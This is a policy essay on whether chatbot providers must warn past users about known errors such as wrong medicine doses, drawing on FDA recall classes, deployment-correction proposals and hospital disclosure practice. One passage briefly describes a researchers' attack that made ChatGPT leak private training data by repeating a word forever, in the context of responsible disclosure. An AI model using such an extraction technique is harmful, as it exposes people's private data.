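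The provider has to make this comparison medicine by medicine. If a chatbot is always wrong about one medicine in 500, its overall error rate is only 0.2 percentage points higher, which is easy to miss. But testing every medicine separately produces false alarms. A provider that tests 5,000 medicines and flags any result that would occur by chance once in 1,000 times should expect about five, so it needs to repeat the test before it writes to anyone. It should also compare the results with the error rate it promised rather than last month's, because a model that has been wrong about a medicine since launch shows no recent rise.

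Letting vendors define their own scope creates a loophole. Cattell and colleagues allow a vendor to exclude known problems that it cannot or will not fix within a year. That exclusion is reasonable for deciding what engineers must repair, but in a duty to warn users it would excuse vendors from warning about some of the longest-lasting flaws.

Some errors are serious enough to report even if they happen only once. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Google's image software labelling a Black person as a gorilla. A single chatbot answer that encouraged a suicide would surely belong in the same group.

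Later proposals make flaws easier to report and detect. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition of a flaw that includes breaches of an "implicit policy", so an error about doses can count even if the provider's documentation doesn't mention them. They surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that most collect only the model's name, although developers also need the version and whether the person used a website, an app or another company's product. Their own form collects these details and can send one report to several developers and public registries. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for pooling complaints from ordinary users, because a pattern may be visible only when they are combined. These reports don't go to people who already have a wrong answer, but they could supply the evidence for a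 notice.

### A test for sending a notice

A confirmed flaw may still be too trivial to warn about. A simple test is to send a notice when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

*chance that the recipient got the error and still relies on it × harm if they do × share of that harm a warning averts > cost per notice*

Each notice takes the reader's time and attention, and may lead them to ignore the next one. All the figures in this table are invented.

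| | Wrong dose, people who asked about the medicine | Wrong dose, every active account | Wrong film date, people known to have received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the error and still relies on it | 20% | 1 in 3,000 | 5% |
| Average harm if so | $500 | $500 | $0.50 |
| Share of harm averted | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Benefit per notice | $30 | $0.05 | Less than $0.01 |
| Cost per notice | $1 | $1 | $1 |
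| Send it? | Yes | No | No |

The first column assumes a fairly poor search, in which 40% of the people on the list received the wrong dose and half of those still rely on it. The $500 is an average. Most people who follow the wrong figure will come to no harm, but each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a poisoning that costs $500,000 in treatment and lost health.

The same wrong dose passes the test in one column and fails in the next because few of the people who used the chatbot in those weeks had asked about the medicine. But a one-line banner would pass even if it went to every active account, as long as it took only two cents' worth of each reader's attention. A provider that can't search its conversations should therefore look for a notice that takes less attention before it decides to say nothing.

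A wrong film date doesn't justify a warning, even when the provider knows exactly who received it. A publisher about to print the date in an encyclopedia would lose more than 50 cents, but the provider usually can't tell which user is that publisher. A public list of errors would help the publisher without bothering anyone else.

A warning can also cause harm, as the FDA's antidepressant warnings may have done, and the provider should subtract that harm from the benefit. If many readers would stop taking a medicine they need, the third figure in the formula could be negative, and the provider would have to rewrite the notice or ask doctors to pass it on.

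Doctors seem to use a similar sliding scale when they tell patients about risks before an operation. In *Anaesthetists' and surgeons' attitudes towards informed consent in the UK*, more than half of each group thought patients should hear about a major risk that affects at least 1 in 1,000 people. For minor risks, 70% favoured disclosure at 1 in 20.

The test has a serious gap, though, because it gives no reason to tell someone whom the error has already injured if a warning can no longer prevent any harm. That person still has a strong claim to know what happened. The Veterans Health Administration's *Disclosure of Adverse Events to Patients* (2012), a handbook for US veterans' hospitals that the agency has since replaced, treats disclosure as an ethical obligation. It requires staff to tell patients about events that caused death or disability, and to offer information about compensation.

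Patients may also reject the idea of an acceptable rate of harm. *Patients' perspectives on quality and patient safety failures* reports on an Australian inquiry into transvaginal mesh, a surgical implant. Women told the inquiry that about 200 cases had been enough to get thalidomide withdrawn, while support groups had counted more than 2,400 women injured by mesh. Investigators still need a rate to tell a flaw from bad luck, but a large number of serious injuries should be enough to start an investigation before the rate is known.

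### Tiers from FDA recalls

Most providers couldn't estimate the harm from each error in dollars, and they would be tempted to choose low figures. The FDA avoids this problem by sorting recalls of food, drugs and medical devices into three classes, whose definitions eCFR reproduces. The agency considers how serious the hazard is, how likely it is to occur and what the consequences would be, according to FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*. The last two columns below suggest how the classes might work for a chatbot.

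| Class | FDA definition | Chatbot error | Possible notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death | A maximum dose that is dangerously high | Individual messages within days, with reminders and a public announcement |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Advice to take a medicine on an empty stomach, which causes nausea | One message, or a banner on the old conversation |
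| III | Harm to health is unlikely | The wrong pill colour in a description of a medicine | An entry in a public list of errors |

The FDA's recall classes don't cover minor violations that wouldn't lead to legal action. The agency calls removing or correcting a product for such a violation a "market withdrawal". The wrong film date belongs in this category because the provider only needs to correct it.

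Under the FDA's rules, a recall needs a strategy as well as a class. The strategy covers how far down the supply chain to go, whether to warn the public and how thoroughly to check that the recall worked. It depends partly on how obvious the defect is to consumers. Users can't easily tell when a fluent answer is wrong, which is a reason to notify them more actively.

The classes cover only health, and AI legislation would have to add other kinds of harm. A voter who misses an election because of a wrong deadline can't get that vote back. A family could lose its home if it is given the wrong deadline for appealing against an eviction. It would make sense to put both errors in the top tier.

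### The deployment corrections proposal

*Deployment corrections*, the 2023 plan by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, approaches severity from the company's side. It lists five kinds of action that a developer can take after release:

- block particular users, or restrict access to approved ones
- limit how often people can use the model
- remove or filter certain capabilities
- prohibit high-stakes uses
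- shut the model down

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what would trigger each action and who has the authority to take it. They suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for a shutdown. The same idea works for notices, since a banner needs less evidence than a message telling someone to call a doctor.

They also want companies to consider refunds or service credits. For individual subscribers, they think a public announcement, an email and a website update may be enough. They add that developers could look to existing US guidelines on recall notices if the law treats an AI model as a consumer product.

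Developers have since shown that they can make such corrections quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. The law has also moved toward requiring quick correction. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes a provision of the EU AI Act that obliges authorities to make a company correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, generally within 15 working days at most. Another article of the Act requires deployers who have reason to think a high-risk system presents such a risk to suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

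There has been less progress on notifying the people affected. The US standards agency NIST has a framework for managing AI risks that includes communicating incidents and errors to "affected communities", as quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). That could cover past users, but the framework is voluntary. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes that organisations name an officer responsible for the risks that remain after they withdraw an AI system. That officer would be well placed to ask who is still relying on the system's errors, such as a wrong dose. Researchers rarely check whether specific legal duties apply when AI causes harm, according to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), so it is hard to tell how well any of this works.

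### Objections to a general duty

Ferrario and Hatherley's worry about overloading users applies to notices too, and O'Brien and colleagues fear that a company's own staff may start to dismiss alerts after too many false alarms. The forgotten Takata recall notices suggest that the concern is justified. It supports setting a threshold for notices rather than sending none. Ferrario and Hatherley want companies to disclose only changes that affect how much a particular group of users should rely on the system. Weighing a notice's benefit against the attention it demands also rules out notices about minor changes.

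If the duty to warn begins only when a company learns of a flaw, companies have a reason not to look for flaws. The Theranos case supports this objection, though AI companies have little reason to raise it. One reply is to extend the duty to flaws that the company should have known about, as American liability law does, and to require regular tests. Outside reports would also help, because a provider can't easily claim ignorance of a dated complaint that also went to a public registry. However, only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports, which may discourage people who fear for their jobs from reporting flaws.

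Company lawyers are likely to worry that a notice will become evidence against the company in court. O'Brien and colleagues mention legal risk only in connection with withdrawing a model, but the Italian regulator did treat OpenAI's voluntary emails about a data leak as a sign that the leak was high-risk. American federal courts offer some protection under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which generally bars an injured person from using safety measures a company took after the injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. But courts can admit the same evidence for other purposes, and the rule does not cover someone injured after the notice. A law could go further by stating that a notice is not an admission of fault. The veterans' handbook shows that a large organisation can tell patients about harm and explain how to claim compensation in the same conversation,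 though a government health service doesn't have shareholders to answer to.

Security researchers have good reason to withhold some details until a company has fixed a flaw. Google researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it reveal private training data. They told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. If an AI system has given users a wrong dose, a delay like that would be indefensible, because an attacker can't exploit the correct figure. Even when a flaw is exploitable, a provider can usually tell users what to do without explaining how the attack works.

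Legislators evidently take small developers' costs seriously, since New York's RAISE Act has a revenue threshold. But a small company with few users has few people to notify, and emailing them is cheap. Finding the flaw and working out whom it affected costs more, but many small companies build on a large provider's model, and that provider could do most of this work for them. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that AI companies might pool the cost of withdrawing a model, as shipowners do with large losses, and such a fund could pay for notices too. Exempting small companies is a cruder solution, because a small company's medical chatbot can recommend a fatal dose as easily as a large company's.

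Finally, a general disclaimer doesn't replace a notice about a known error, even if the provider says it has already warned everyone. OpenAI told the Italian regulator that it informs users ChatGPT can make mistakes. Such disclaimers are useful and may reduce the number of people who rely on a wrong answer, which lowers the benefit of a notice in the test. But they cover the errors users should expect, and the father can't learn from one that the provider now knows the figure on his card is wrong. Courts may not accept a general excuse either. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$812, as Popchanovska and colleagues report.

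### Who should decide

The provider has the data and can act fastest, but it also bears the cost and embarrassment of a warning. If the provider alone decided whether to warn users, it would be tempted to conclude that the harm was small.

A regulator has less reason than the company to play down a flaw. In the United States, companies usually carry out food and drug recalls themselves, but the FDA assigns the hazard class. A new regulator for chatbots would need staff who could assess errors in medicine, law and elections. It might also be too slow to respond to an error about voting discovered eight days before polling day.

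Cattell and colleagues prefer an independent panel. If a vendor rejects a report, the person who sent it could appeal to the panel, which could examine confidential data that the vendor wouldn't show to an outsider. They expect vendors and reporters to settle most cases without it. The panel would decide only whether a flaw exists, so its role would have to be expanded for it to decide whether past users should be told.

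The veterans' health service had a system for deciding when an error was serious enough to tell patients about. Under its 2012 handbook, the process began when staff found that a harmful or potentially harmful event was "not an isolated case" but affected multiple patients. Managers had 24 hours to report it. If the case was not clearly trivial, a panel of experts judged the risk. A negligible risk required no disclosure, and a clinically significant one required it. If the experts couldn't determine the risk, a review board considered wider questions, such as the burden on patients and how the decision would look to an outsider. A senior official made the final decision. A directive from October 2018 now governs these disclosures, according to VA OIG, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs.

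In healthcare, it is often unclear whether an error harmed anyone. A hospital may discover that it cleaned its endoscopes incorrectly but not know whether anyone caught an infection. *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events* reports that health organisations struggle to decide whether to notify patients in such cases, but that patients respond best to full disclosure. Chatbot providers will face the same uncertainty whenever they know that people used a flawed version but not what it told each person.

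The agency's lawyers had a seat on the review board but no vote, a rule that AI companies could easily copy. The board also had to report how many members disagreed and why. It was not independent, however, since its voting members came from within the agency.

Combining the three seems better than relying on any one. The provider would have to warn people immediately when the danger was clear, and send uncertain cases to an outside panel within a fixed number of days. A regulator could overrule either. While the panel deliberated, the provider could block new answers on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production. A provider could similarly let any member of its support staff impose a block. The provider should also record the figures behind any decision about a notice, so that the panel or regulator can check them.
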